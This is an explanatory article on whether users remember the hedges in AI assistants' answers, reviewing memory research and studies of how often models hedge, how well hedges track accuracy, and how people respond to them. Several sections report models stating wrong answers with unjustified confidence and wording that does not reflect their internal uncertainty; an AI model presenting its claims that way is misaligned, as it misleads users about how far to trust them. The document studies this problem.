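# Do users remember an AI assistant's hedges, or only the claims they qualify?

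## What would it mean to remember a hedge?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT sometimes hedge their answers with phrases like "probably" or "I could be mistaken", or by noting that the studies so far are small. People often use these answers long after reading them, when they make a decision or pass the information on. Whether they remember the doubt for as long as the claim is partly a question about memory, and psychologists have studied versions of it for decades, mostly with trivia, news reports and advertising claims.

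Suppose a user who takes a daily medicine asks an assistant about a herbal supplement. The assistant replies that the supplement probably interferes with the medicine, though the only evidence is one small study. Two weeks later, a friend on the same medicine is thinking of buying the supplement and asks what the user knows about it. The user might answer "it interferes", "it may interfere, nobody is sure", or "I read something about that somewhere".

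The assistant runs on a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It writes an answer by repeating that prediction, one word or part of a word at a time. This favours sentences that resemble good answers, and a false sentence about a supplement can resemble a good answer as closely as a true one does. Many assistants also search the web before they answer, which shifts some of the risk of error to the pages they retrieve but doesn't remove it. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that models produce plausible but wrong information with unjustified confidence. This is one reason the researchers want models to put their doubts into words.

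### Hedges, caveats, disclaimers and numbers

The word "probably" in the reply is a hedge, which is wording that marks a claim as less than certain. The claim it qualifies is that the supplement interferes with the medicine. Hedges can be longer than a word. To show a program how to pick hedges out of models' answers, *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) lists examples such as "perhaps", "my tentative answer is" and "I can't respond with certainty".

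The remark about the single small study is a caveat, a stated reason or condition that limits a particular claim. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, make the same distinction between hedges and caveats in public health messages, under other names. They call words like "might" and "could" lexical hedges, and they call it discourse-based hedging when a communicator admits, for instance, that a small sample makes a result unreliable. A disclaimer is a general notice about the whole system, such as "this assistant can make mistakes". Because it applies equally to every answer, it gives the user no reason to doubt the supplement claim more than any other.

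An assistant can also express its doubt as a number: "I am about 70% sure that the supplement interferes with your medicine." Numbers seem more precise than words, although people tend to take a round figure such as 65 or 70 as an approximation. According to Ulmer and colleagues, people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance, with an average of 42%, so two users could both remember the word and still hold very different beliefs.

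Some hedges have little to do with whether a claim is true. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (Paige, Soubki and colleagues, 2024) lists softening criticism among the uses of hedges and adopts earlier linguists' distinction between approximators and shields. "Sort of" is an approximator, so a supplement that "sort of" interferes does interfere, but only weakly or in an unusual way. "I think" is a shield, and so in effect is "probably", because the speaker holds back from full commitment and the interference may not exist at all. Users need to remember the shields, and only when they are informative, meaning that they appear more often on claims that are more likely to be wrong. If an assistant used "probably" equally often on true and false claims, a user who forgot the word would lose no information about which claims were true.

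### What could still be there after two weeks

"Remembering the hedge" could mean at least four things, and the friend's question might turn up any of them without the others.

The user might remember the hedge's exact wording, though this is perhaps what they are least likely to retain. Memory researchers distinguish verbatim memory, which holds the words, from gist memory, which holds the overall meaning. Patson and Husband (2026) note in *The impact of implicit scalar alternatives on the products of language comprehension* that people remember small function words such as "some" and "all" less accurately than content words. "Might" is also a function word. "Probably" has a little more content, but it too changes how strongly a sentence makes its claim without changing the topic.

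Or users might remember the gist, a sense that there was some doubt. Fuzzy-trace theory, the source of the distinction between verbatim and gist memory, holds that people form both in parallel as they read, so they can forget the words and keep the gist. *A New Look at Vaccination Behaviors and Intentions*, which applies the theory to flu vaccination, describes gist as the bottom-line meaning of what people have read or heard. But that meaning may not include the hedge. A cautious patient may well take the bottom line of the assistant's reply to be "don't take the two together", which is sensible but leaves out the doubt.

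The user might also know that the information came from an AI, which can be a reason for caution even if they have forgotten the answer's wording. But people don't always take in the source in the first place. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) gave 774 German adults a short nutrition text written by ChatGPT, with a line below it naming ChatGPT for about half of them. Only 41.5% of those shown the line could identify the source after rating the text and drafting a message about it. This figure applies better to people who come across AI text in a forwarded message or on a web page, since someone who types a question into a chat window can hardly miss that an AI answered.

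Finally, the user might still hold a suitably tentative belief, thinking that the supplement more likely than not interferes but not being very surprised to learn otherwise. The hedge was meant to keep the belief tentative, and remembering the wording, the gist and the source matters mainly because it helps the user do that.

### Losing the hedge and keeping the belief

A user can end up with the right belief without remembering the word "probably". *The Relationship Between Memory and Judgment* (Hastie and Park, 1986) distinguishes judgements people form online, as information arrives, from those they build later from what they can recall. A user who reads a hedged reply and thinks "likely enough that I'll leave it, but I should ask the pharmacist" has already turned the hedge into a degree of belief. Two weeks later, the user can recall that judgement without remembering the words that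 led to it.

Mason, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation*, found signs that people remember less of what they see when they are also judging it. Their participants saw sequences of seven amounts in an invented currency, and had either to recall the numbers or to bid for the sequence, which was worth the average of its numbers. People who knew that they would only have to recall got 61% of the numbers right. People who knew that either task might follow got 50%, apparently because they were also working out the value as they went. Their bids were about as accurate as those of people who only ever had to bid. Each sequence lasted under twenty seconds, which is very different from reading medical advice, and nobody was tested a day or more later. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that people who recall an answer's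 wording poorly have formed a poor belief from it.

Losing the hedge matters more when the judgement comes later. Hastie and Park suggested that people rely on memory when they did not expect to have to make a judgement. Suppose the user had asked about sleep, and the interaction with the medicine came up in passing. The user had no decision to make about it, and so may well not have formed a judgement to remember. When the friend asks, the user has to form a belief from memory, and if they remember only the claim, that belief will be firmer than the reply warranted.

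In the opposite failure, the user remembers the hedge word for word but ignores it. The user may have taken "probably" as politeness, or as something assistants always add, and treated the interference as settled from the start. The user's memory is accurate, so a test that asked only for the wording would give this user a perfect score.

### How to measure what has lasted

The simplest test is to ask users what the assistant's answer was and check whether they include the hedge. A recognition test is easier for them. Patson and Husband showed readers a sentence from an earlier story, either unchanged or with "some" changed to "all" or "none", and the same method could be used for hedges by swapping "probably interferes" and "definitely interferes". To test memory for gist, a question with a few broad options is enough. The vaccination researchers ask people whether the risk is "none", "low",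 "medium" or "high" because people tend to store gist at about that level of precision.

Either way, the score should count only claims that the user remembers, since a user who has forgotten a claim cannot remember its hedge. Another reason for this condition is that a hedge may affect whether users remember the claim itself. Paige and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners remembered hedged details of a story better than unhedged ones. The model for a conditional score comes from research on source memory, which is memory for where information came from rather than for the information itself. A user who recalls the interaction but cannot tell whether it came from an assistant, a leaflet or a neighbour remembers the information but not its source.

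Berres, Erdfelder and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Does sleep benefit source memory?*, used such a score for pictures that had appeared on the left or the right of a screen, and they explain its weakness, which is guessing. Put "hedged" and "unhedged" in place of left and right, and their model gives the chance C that a user correctly labels a hedged claim as hedged, given that the user says the claim is familiar:

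C = [Dd + D(1 − d)a + (1 − D)bg] / [D + (1 − D)b]

Here D is the chance that the user truly recognises the claim, and d the chance that the user then also remembers its hedge. The other letters are guessing rates: a is the chance of guessing "hedged" for a recognised claim, b the chance of calling an unrecognised claim familiar, and g the chance of guessing "hedged" for a claim of that kind. If the user recognises every claim, the formula simplifies to d + (1 − d)a. A user who remembers no hedges (d = 0) but assumes that assistants hedge nearly everything (a = 0.9) would then score 90% on hedged claims. A test can correct for this by including unhedged claims, on which the same user would score 10%, and averaging the two scores. An average of 50% then means no memory for hedges, and 70% means that the user remembers the hedge on about 40% of the claims, provided that hedged and unhedged claims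 are equally memorable.

Belief is measured differently, with truth ratings, in which participants judge on a scale how likely a statement is to be true. Ratings of old statements are subject to the truth effect, the tendency for people to rate a statement as truer simply because they have seen it before. In the typical experiment, participants first see statements whose truth they are unlikely to know and later rate a mixture of those statements and new ones (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*). Stanley, Yang and Marsh (2019), in *When the Unlikely Becomes Likely*, ran this test with qualified statements and a two-day gap, and participants still rated the qualified statements as truer than new ones.

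A study of hedges also needs claims that people have already read without a hedge. Suppose people rate their belief in claims from 0 to 100, and the average is 45 for new claims, 65 for claims they read without a hedge, and 60 for claims they read with one. Reading a hedged claim then raises belief by 15 points compared with never seeing it, but the hedge still lowers belief by 5 points compared with reading the claim unhedged. Reporting only one of these results would mislead readers. Neither result shows whether 60 is the right level, which depends on how often claims with that hedge turn out to be true. An average of 60 could also come from half the users at 90 and half at 30.

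Asking users to rate a claim when they first read it changes how they rate it later. Ye and colleagues list rating accuracy at first exposure among the ways researchers have tried to shrink the truth effect. To see whether the belief has hardened without this problem, a study could use separate groups, one that rates the claim immediately and one that rates it only after the delay.

Decisions are the measure closest to what matters, but they are the hardest to interpret. Researchers can measure them months after a conversation. In one study in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people who had talked with an AI or a professional canvasser about giving to charity made a new donation decision about four and a half months afterwards, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect. In other studies in the same paper, which measured attitudes, the AI still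 had a small effect after 5 to 10 months. Topics and participants differed, so the contrast proves little, but ratings and actions clearly need separate tests.

In the supplement case, a user may make the same decision whether or not they remember the hedge. Someone who thinks there is only a 30% chance that the supplement interferes with the medicine may still skip the supplement, because it is optional and the medicine is not. The hedge would be critical if the reply had instead said the supplement was "probably safe" with the medicine, since a user who remembered only "safe" might take it without asking anyone.

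### Where the evidence has to come from

No published experiment appears to have given people an AI assistant's hedged answers and tested whether they remembered the hedges days or weeks later. The closest, *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), tests whether people remember which ideas they produced with AI. Most of the relevant evidence therefore concerns reasons for doubt other than hedges, and messages other than AI answers.

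In psychology, a discounting cue is anything that gives a reader reason to doubt a message. A hedge would qualify, and so would an unreliable source. In the sleeper effect, a message that people at first discounted becomes more influential over time. The usual explanation is that people remember the message but no longer connect it with the cue, so they lose their reason to doubt it.

A truth tag is what memory stores about a statement's status, such as the label "true", "false" or "uncertain". *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity* describes mixed findings on whether people remember "true" better than "false". In the continued influence effect, people continue to use information in their reasoning after someone has retracted it. For example, the assistant might withdraw its claim about the supplement the next day, and the user might keep warning friends about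 the interaction.

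## How often do AI assistants hedge, and how much do the hedges tell a reader?

How much users can lose by forgetting hedges depends on how often assistants hedge and how informative those hedges are. In the newest count of ordinary answers, most had no hedge, including three-quarters of the wrong ones.

### Hedges in ordinary answers

Early assistants rarely hedged. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, between June and November 2023. When the researchers simply asked the question, about 5% of the answers expressed any certainty or doubt. When they told the models to say how certain they were, 65% did, but most of the models used phrases like "I'm certain" more often than hedges. The researchers traced this partly to training, in which developers adjust a model using people's judgements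 of which of two answers is better. Those people tended to mark down expressions of uncertainty.

In a much more recent study, *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (models anyone can download) in May 2026. They didn't ask for a confidence level, so the hedges they counted are the kind an ordinary user would see. Their figures imply that about 17% of the answers had a hedge such as "I think" or "might". The share would have been higher if they had counted "likely" as a hedge instead of grouping it with plain statements, and perhaps also if they hadn't told the models to be concise.

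Some models express confidence or doubt much more often than others. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports that 67% of a question-answering system's answers contained no word of confidence or doubt when it ran on Qwen, compared with 29% when it ran on Llama.

Models don't reliably hedge even when they have to guess. Sadi and colleagues also asked each of their questions with a key piece missing, for example "Of which tribe was this chief?" without Geronimo's name. About a third of the time, the models asked what the user meant or declined to answer. They answered the rest, and 52% of those answers were wrong. Fewer than 6% of the answers mentioned the missing information or stated an assumption about it. Hedges appeared in 27% of the wrong answers, compared with 22% of the wrong answers to the complete questions, a difference that chance could explain.

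### Disclaimers and advice to see a doctor

Disclaimers have become rarer, at least in one count of medical answers. In early 2025, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common patient questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. The share of answers explicitly stating that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice was 26.3% for the 2022 model, 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for the 2024 models and 0.97% for the 2025 models. The 2022 figure rests on a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the rate kept falling after that. For questions about medication safety and drug interactions, which would include the one about the supplement, the rate across all years was 2.5%.

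Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, and including it gives a very different result. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 227 real queries from patients with undiagnosed symptoms, and 97% of the 908 answers advised seeing a professional. Grok 3, which was in both studies, wrote no disclaimers in Sharma's count, but 89% of its answers in Reis's study plainly told the patient to see a professional, often urgently. The questions also differed, since someone describing an unexplained pain is more likely to need a doctor than someone asking a general health question.

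Even the rate of explicit disclaimers varies with the task. GPT-4o included one in 96.9% of its answers about hip X-rays in *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), but the three versions of GPT-4o that Sharma and colleagues tested on mammograms included one in at most 11.7% of answers. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026), health disclaimers appeared in 82.8% of text answers about low back pain and in 28% of answers when the question involved an image.

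None of this helps a user much in deciding which claims to doubt. Reis and colleagues found that all four models gave stronger advice to see a doctor when the symptoms were more urgent. But urgency measures how dangerous the illness might be, not whether the assistant is right about it. Remembering the advice to see a doctor is useful to a patient, but that advice is little evidence of whether the rest of the answer was true.

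### Do hedges mark the wrong answers?

In Sadi and colleagues' study, hedges were a weak sign that an answer was wrong. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A hedged answer was wrong 64.0% of the time, and an unhedged one 40.2% of the time.

Researchers often summarise this kind of result with AUROC. Suppose a reader sees one right and one wrong answer, picks the more doubtfully worded one as wrong, and guesses at random if the wording is equally doubtful. AUROC is the share of such pairs the reader gets right, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Sadi and colleagues' models scored 0.56. In *MRI-Eval* (2026), which analysed 5,460 free-text answers about MRI scanners from four models, the score was about 0.50, so the hedges did not help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

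Hedges can do better than this. *Don't Pick a Winner* gives the accuracy of the system's answers according to the words they contained:

| Wording of the answer | Right, with Qwen | Right, with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |
| No such word | 58.7% | 61.1% |

Both models' accuracy falls steadily as their wording becomes more doubtful. But the largest group of Qwen's answers, those with no such wording, was right less than 60% of the time.

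Instructing a model to hedge when unsure also helps. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, asked models questions with and without such an instruction. On PopQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the instruction raised AUROC from 0.57 to 0.67 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.57 to 0.71 for a large Qwen3 model. Some of this gain may come from outright refusals, which the researchers counted as the lowest possible confidence. Few users are likely to add such an instruction, so the lower figures are probably closer to what they see.

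### Do the words match the model's own uncertainty?

A model's hedges could be uninformative for two reasons. The model may have no usable signal of when it is likely to be wrong, or it may have one that doesn't affect its wording. To tell these apart, researchers need an estimate of the model's uncertainty that doesn't depend on how it phrases its answer. They usually get one by asking the same question many times and checking how much the answers agree.

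Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, did this with 16 models and 10 sets of questions. They split each answer into its separate claims, and had another model score how decisively the answer worded each claim, from 0 to 1. Then they drew 20 more answers to the same question. The model's confidence in a claim was the share of those answers that supported it, with unclear cases counting as half. The score for an answer is

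F = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

where the average runs over the claims in the answer. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant writes "the supplement interferes with your medicine", with a decisiveness of 1, and that only 12 of the 20 other answers support the claim. Its confidence is 0.6, so the score is 0.6. If "probably interferes" has a decisiveness of 0.7, that wording would score 0.9.

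The researchers then averaged these scores so that every level of confidence counted equally. A model that never hedges would score 0.5, because its decisiveness is always 1, its score on each claim is simply its confidence, and the average of all confidence levels from 0 to 1 is 0.5. Without an instruction to express uncertainty, all 16 models scored close to 0.5 or below it. Their wording was close to fully decisive even when their answers varied a great deal from one attempt to the next, so it didn't reflect the uncertainty that this variation signalled.

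Asking for hedges raised the scores somewhat. With the best of several simple prompts for each set of questions, the models' averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. What the researchers call metacognitive prompts, which tell the model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and give it examples of hedges, worked better. On PopQA, they raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reached a similar result with a different method. Across 30 models, the confidence that models reported was on average only weakly related to the probabilities they computed internally.

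Models can have trouble choosing the right hedge. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, sets of simulated predictions and asked them to describe how likely an event was, using phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models also had to describe how certain the prediction itself was, based on the amount of evidence behind it, which is roughly what a caveat about a single small study conveys. They usually chose the same phrase for the same input, but their phrases often didn't follow the order of the numbers. They did worse on the certainty of the prediction than on the likelihood of the event, and giving them the exact figures didn't solve the problem.

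*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* suggests that users who remember only that an assistant hedged, and not which hedge it used, often keep most of the information in the hedge. The researchers told 13 models to hedge when uncertain, then used the resampling method to measure each model's average confidence in the sentences where it used each hedge. The averages for different hedges were close together and shifted from one set of questions to another. The models did keep their hedges in a fairly stable order of confidence, but mainly because the researchers had included "no hedge" as one of the categories. With that category removed, the average correlation between the orders on different sets of questions fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 0.88 to 0.27 for one of the Qwen models. The choice of hedge is more informative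 in some other systems. In the table above, answers with "not sure" were right 13 to 21 percentage points less often than those with "likely".

Developers can also train models to hedge more faithfully. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, had a model put a confidence score after each sentence of its answer, and rewarded it when the scores matched how often its other answers agreed. They also had the model predict how well its scores would match. Among the better answers, those with more accurate predictions counted up to twice as much in training. Another model then turned the scores into hedges.

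On an improved version of the *MetaFaith* score, this raised Llama 3.1 8B from 0.60 to 0.82 and Qwen3 8B from 0.54 to 0.83, without making either less accurate. The larger GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, given only metacognitive prompts, scored 0.61 and 0.70.

A hedge that faithfully reflects a model's confidence can still mislead. A model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times counts as fully confident, so by this standard it should state that answer plainly. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested models that write out long working before they answer, and estimated confidence in the steps of that working in three ways. For QwQ-32B on a set of very hard expert questions, the three estimates averaged 0.82, 0.70 and 0.61, but only 11% of its answers were right. Matching the model's wording to any of these estimates would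 have left readers far too confident.

### What a forgotten hedge costs

Suppose an assistant makes 100 claims. It leaves 70 unhedged, of which 90% are true, and hedges the other 30, of which 50% are true. These figures are invented, and the 90% is generous compared with the models above. We can score a reader's beliefs by their mean squared error. Each belief is a number from 0 to 1, a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0, and the score is the average squared difference between the two. Lower is better, and a reader who believed everything at 0.5 would score 0.25.

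A reader who remembers the hedges believes the unhedged claims at 0.9 and the hedged ones at 0.5. A reader who has forgotten them believes everything at 0.9. Their errors are:

Hedges remembered: 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.138

Hedges forgotten: 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.41 = 0.186

The first term, for the unhedged claims, is the same for both readers. The 0.41 comes from believing at 0.9 a group of claims that are only half true (0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9²). The difference between the two readers is 0.048, and in general it is

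cost of forgetting = h(u − q)²

where h is the share of claims with a hedge, u the share of unhedged claims that are true, and q the share of hedged claims that are true. If 85% of the hedged claims were true instead of 50%, the cost would be 0.3 × 0.05², or 0.00075, which is almost nothing.

A reader who remembers that some claims were hedged, but not which ones, can undo a little under a third of the error that forgetting added. Of the 100 claims, 78 are true, and believing each one with 0.78 confidence gives an error of 0.172.

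With measured figures, a reader loses much less by forgetting hedges than in the invented example. Sadi and colleagues' numbers give a loss of 0.17 × (0.598 − 0.360)², or about 0.01. The answers in *Don't Pick a Winner* give about 0.005 with Qwen and 0.011 with Llama. With Qwen, a reader would lose about twice as much by forgetting "I am confident" as by forgetting all the hedges, because the confident answers were more common and were right much more often than the plain ones.

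These calculations assume that readers know how far to trust a plain answer, which in Sadi and colleagues' study would mean giving it about a 0.6 probability of being correct. Many readers are probably more trusting than that, because people in Zhou and colleagues' experiments relied on plain statements about as often as on confident ones. If a reader gave plain answers a probability of 0.9, forgetting the hedges would add 0.05 to that reader's error instead of 0.01. But trusting plain answers that much already adds about 0.08, and remembering every hedge would not reduce it.

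Even an uninformative hedge can help such a trusting reader by lowering a belief that was too high. But trusting the assistant a little less in general would do the same for every answer, and the reader wouldn't need to remember which ones had hedges. Forgetting the hedge on a particular claim matters only to the extent that hedges are informative. When they are, forgetting one can do serious harm even if the average effect is small, because the average counts a claim that someone acts on, such as whether a supplement is safe with a medicine, the same as a piece of trivia.

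## What does a hedge do while the user is reading the answer?

Users can forget a hedge only if they took it in while reading, and experiments suggest they usually do. People who read "I'm not sure, but" tend to have less confidence in an answer than people who read the same answer without it. Hedges have a smaller and less consistent effect on what people then decide, and general disclaimers have little measurable effect on either confidence or decisions. Forgetting a hedge should only undo its initial effect, so if the hedge lowered someone's belief in a claim by five points, forgetting it should raise that belief by only about five.

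### "I'm not sure, but" on medical questions

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first large experiments on hedges in an AI system's answers. In September 2023, the researchers gave 404 American online workers eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople could not answer from memory. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, but the researchers presented them, with links to sources, as a fictional search engine's. Four of the eight answers were wrong, and participants could look up anything they wanted.

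One group saw plain answers beginning "Yes" or "No". For a second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For a third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group saw no AI answers. The researchers picked at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

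Participants who saw only plain answers rated their confidence in the system's answers at 3.95 out of 5 and agreed with 80.9% of them. With first-person hedges on half of the answers, confidence was 3.66 and agreement 74.8%. With impersonal hedges, the figures were 3.80 and 77.6%, and the differences from plain answers could be due to chance. People without the AI gave the same answer as the system 58.4% of the time. If agreement above that rate is the system's influence, first-person hedges removed about a quarter of it.

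Those hedges also made people more accurate. The first-person group got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% for the group with plain answers. But the improvement was not confined to the hedged answers. Within the first-person group, people got 75.7% right when the answer had a hedge and 73.6% when it did not. The researchers' breakdown by whether the system was right shows where the two wordings differed:

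| Answers participants saw | System wrong, plain answer | System wrong, hedged answer | System right, plain answer | System right, hedged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All plain | 33.0% | – | 88.5% | – |
| Half with impersonal hedges | 32.8% | 48.0% | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Half with first-person hedges | 43.6% | 52.0% | 92.9% | 89.2% |

*Share of questions that participants answered correctly.*

When the system was wrong, impersonal hedges helped people only on the answers that had them. First-person hedges seem to have made people more careful with the unhedged answers too. This breakdown was exploratory, and each participant contributed only a couple of answers to each figure, so the pattern could be chance. But participants' explanations of the hedges fit it. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the uncertainty to limits of the AI, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group, where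 people more often mentioned a hard question or conflicting sources. The first-person group was also less keen to use the system in future.

If the pattern is real, users may remember different things from the two wordings. Someone who reads "I'm not sure" as a fact about the assistant might become generally wary of it, while someone who reads "it's not clear" as a fact about the supplement has a doubt about the claim itself, which is more useful when a friend asks about it two weeks later.

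Since the hedges were random, they must have helped by making people check, or at least think harder. In the first-person group, 34.1% of participants' final answers drew on their own internet search when the system had hedged, compared with 23.0% when it hadn't. A user who checks can remember what they found, which is better than remembering a hedge. Many errors remained despite the checking. On the questions the system got wrong, people with no AI were right 64.7% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the first-person group as a whole.

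Participants also rated their confidence in their own final answers, and the hedges barely affected these ratings. The first-person group gave 4.26 out of 5 when the system had hedged and 4.42 when it hadn't. Some of them had resolved the doubt by looking the answer up, and others may simply have chosen "yes" or "no" and stopped doubting. Either way, they had little of the hedge's doubt left when they moved on to the next question.

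### Which words people respond to

Hedges had a far larger effect in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, whose participants decided whether to rely on a simulated AI's trivia answer or look it up themselves. With "I'm sure it's", 88% relied on the AI. That share fell to 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 16% with "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess", and 4% with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

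People relied on "It's most likely" 84% of the time, as often as on "I am sure it's". Taken literally, "most likely" means that the answer could be wrong, but people treated it as an endorsement. A user who later remembers such an answer as a plain fact may never have registered the doubt, rather than forgotten it.

"I'm not sure" probably had a much stronger effect in this experiment than in Kim's for two reasons. Zhou's participants saw little besides the phrase, while Kim's saw a full answer with links. Zhou's participants could also choose to look the answer up instead of relying on the AI, while Kim's had to answer "yes" or "no" and so would often agree with the system whatever they thought of it.

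In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied both the hedge and the amount of text around it. Across their two main experiments, 301 Americans each saw 40 questions with an answer from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. In the first experiment, the models explained their answers in their usual way. In the second, the researchers had the models say in their explanations that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure".

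With the usual explanations, people overestimated how often the models were right. The researchers measured the mismatch with expected calibration error, or ECE. They sorted the estimates into bands, such as 80% to 90%, and compared each band's average estimate with how often those answers were in fact right:

ECE = sum over bands of (n / N) × |c − a|

Here n is the number of estimates in the band, N is the total number of estimates, c is the band's average estimate, and a is the share of its answers that were right. For example, suppose half the estimates average 90%, the other half average 60%, and 50% of the answers in each half are right. The ECE is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. In the GPT-3.5 experiments it was about 0.29, whether or not people thought they knew the topic.

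Part of that error comes from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50% to 63% of the set right, and participants had no way to know it was so hard. A better test is whether participants could tell right answers from wrong ones. On AUROC, which measures this and is 0.5 at chance, they scored 0.59 or 0.60 with the usual explanations. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, scored 0.75 to 0.78.

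For all three models, people gave "sure" answers the highest probability, "somewhat sure" answers a lower one, and "not sure" answers the lowest. This is good evidence that people notice hedges and rank them correctly, at least when the hedges come at the start of an answer and differ as plainly as these do.

But people were more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and more confident in short ones than in a single sentence giving the answer and the hedge. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Some long explanations also undercut their own hedge. One from GPT-3.5, about two carts that collide and stick together, began with a statement that the model was not completely sure of its answer and ended with the unhedged claim that the carts "would indeed have the same velocity".

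To estimate what would happen if the hedges matched the models' internal confidence, the researchers then kept only the estimates where the wording a participant happened to see fitted the model's probability. In that subset, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They lacked the knowledge to find a better answer, so they went along with the model's choice 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the answer they rejected was right 39% of the time.

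A moderate hedge can serve users better than a strong one. Xu, Song and Lee had 156 people play Codenames, a word-guessing game, with help from a simulated AI that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty led to the highest trust, satisfaction and performance, whether or not the AI's advice was accurate. Players who read a strong hedge may have rejected good hints, since even an uncertain hint is useful in a guessing game. Players who saw low uncertainty may have relied too much on the AI when it was wrong. The result may not carry over to medical advice, where a user can ask a pharmacist instead of guessing.

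Effects are smaller in some newer work. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, includes an experiment in which about 200 people made decisions with AI advice. They rated their confidence in those decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was low, a small but statistically reliable difference. Some participants also read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which is similar to a caveat. Their confidence and self-reported reliance on the AI did not differ from those of participants who read an explanation of the AI's verdict or no explanation.

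### When the hedge is on a right answer

In an experiment reported in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked with a partner on a task over several turns and accepted or rejected what it did. In one condition the researchers, who knew which turns were wrong, put a hedge on exactly those. People accepted 34% of the wrong turns in this condition, compared with 59% in a condition without hedges. They accepted the right turns about as often in both.

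The same hedges lowered people's ratings of how confident their partner seemed by 50 points out of 100, but lowered their ratings of how likely the partner was to be correct by only 17. So people noticed the hedges, but their own confidence in the turn fell only about a third as much as their partner's seemed to.

In a second condition, the researchers used a more realistic method of placing the hedges, and 69% of the hedged turns were wrong. Acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 57% to 41%, a drop that could be chance. Acceptance of the right turns hedged by mistake fell by 37 points, from 87% to 49%. The hedges made people more cautious but no better at choosing, since for every 100 hedged turns they accepted about 11 fewer wrong ones (69 × 0.158) and about 11 fewer right ones (31 × 0.37).

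That 69% is close to the 64% of hedged answers that were wrong in Sadi and colleagues' count of ordinary assistants' unprompted hedges. If users respond to assistants' hedges as people did in this experiment, the hedges lead them to reject about as many correct answers as wrong ones. A user who forgot such a hedge would lose some protection against wrong answers and regain some correct beliefs. The comparison is loose, because in real use people often search after rejecting an answer, and may then find that it was correct.

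Where an interface displays the doubt also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment, compared three displays of a language model's uncertainty with no display. Marking uncertainty on individual tokens, which are words or parts of words, made people agree with the AI more often. Giving one level of uncertainty for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. Marking uncertainty on the relationships that the answer described also lowered their confidence, but people who saw these marks did fewer web searches and clicked fewer links. They seem to have used the display instead of checking. Users of such a display could end up neither remembering the doubt nor having searched for the answer.

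### What users do next

People in these experiments had to answer a question or rate an answer, whereas users of real assistants often just carry on with the conversation. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, from conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to donate. They used a language model to sort the users' replies into checking (such as "Are you sure?"), challenging (a correction or rival answer) and accepting (carrying on without doing either).

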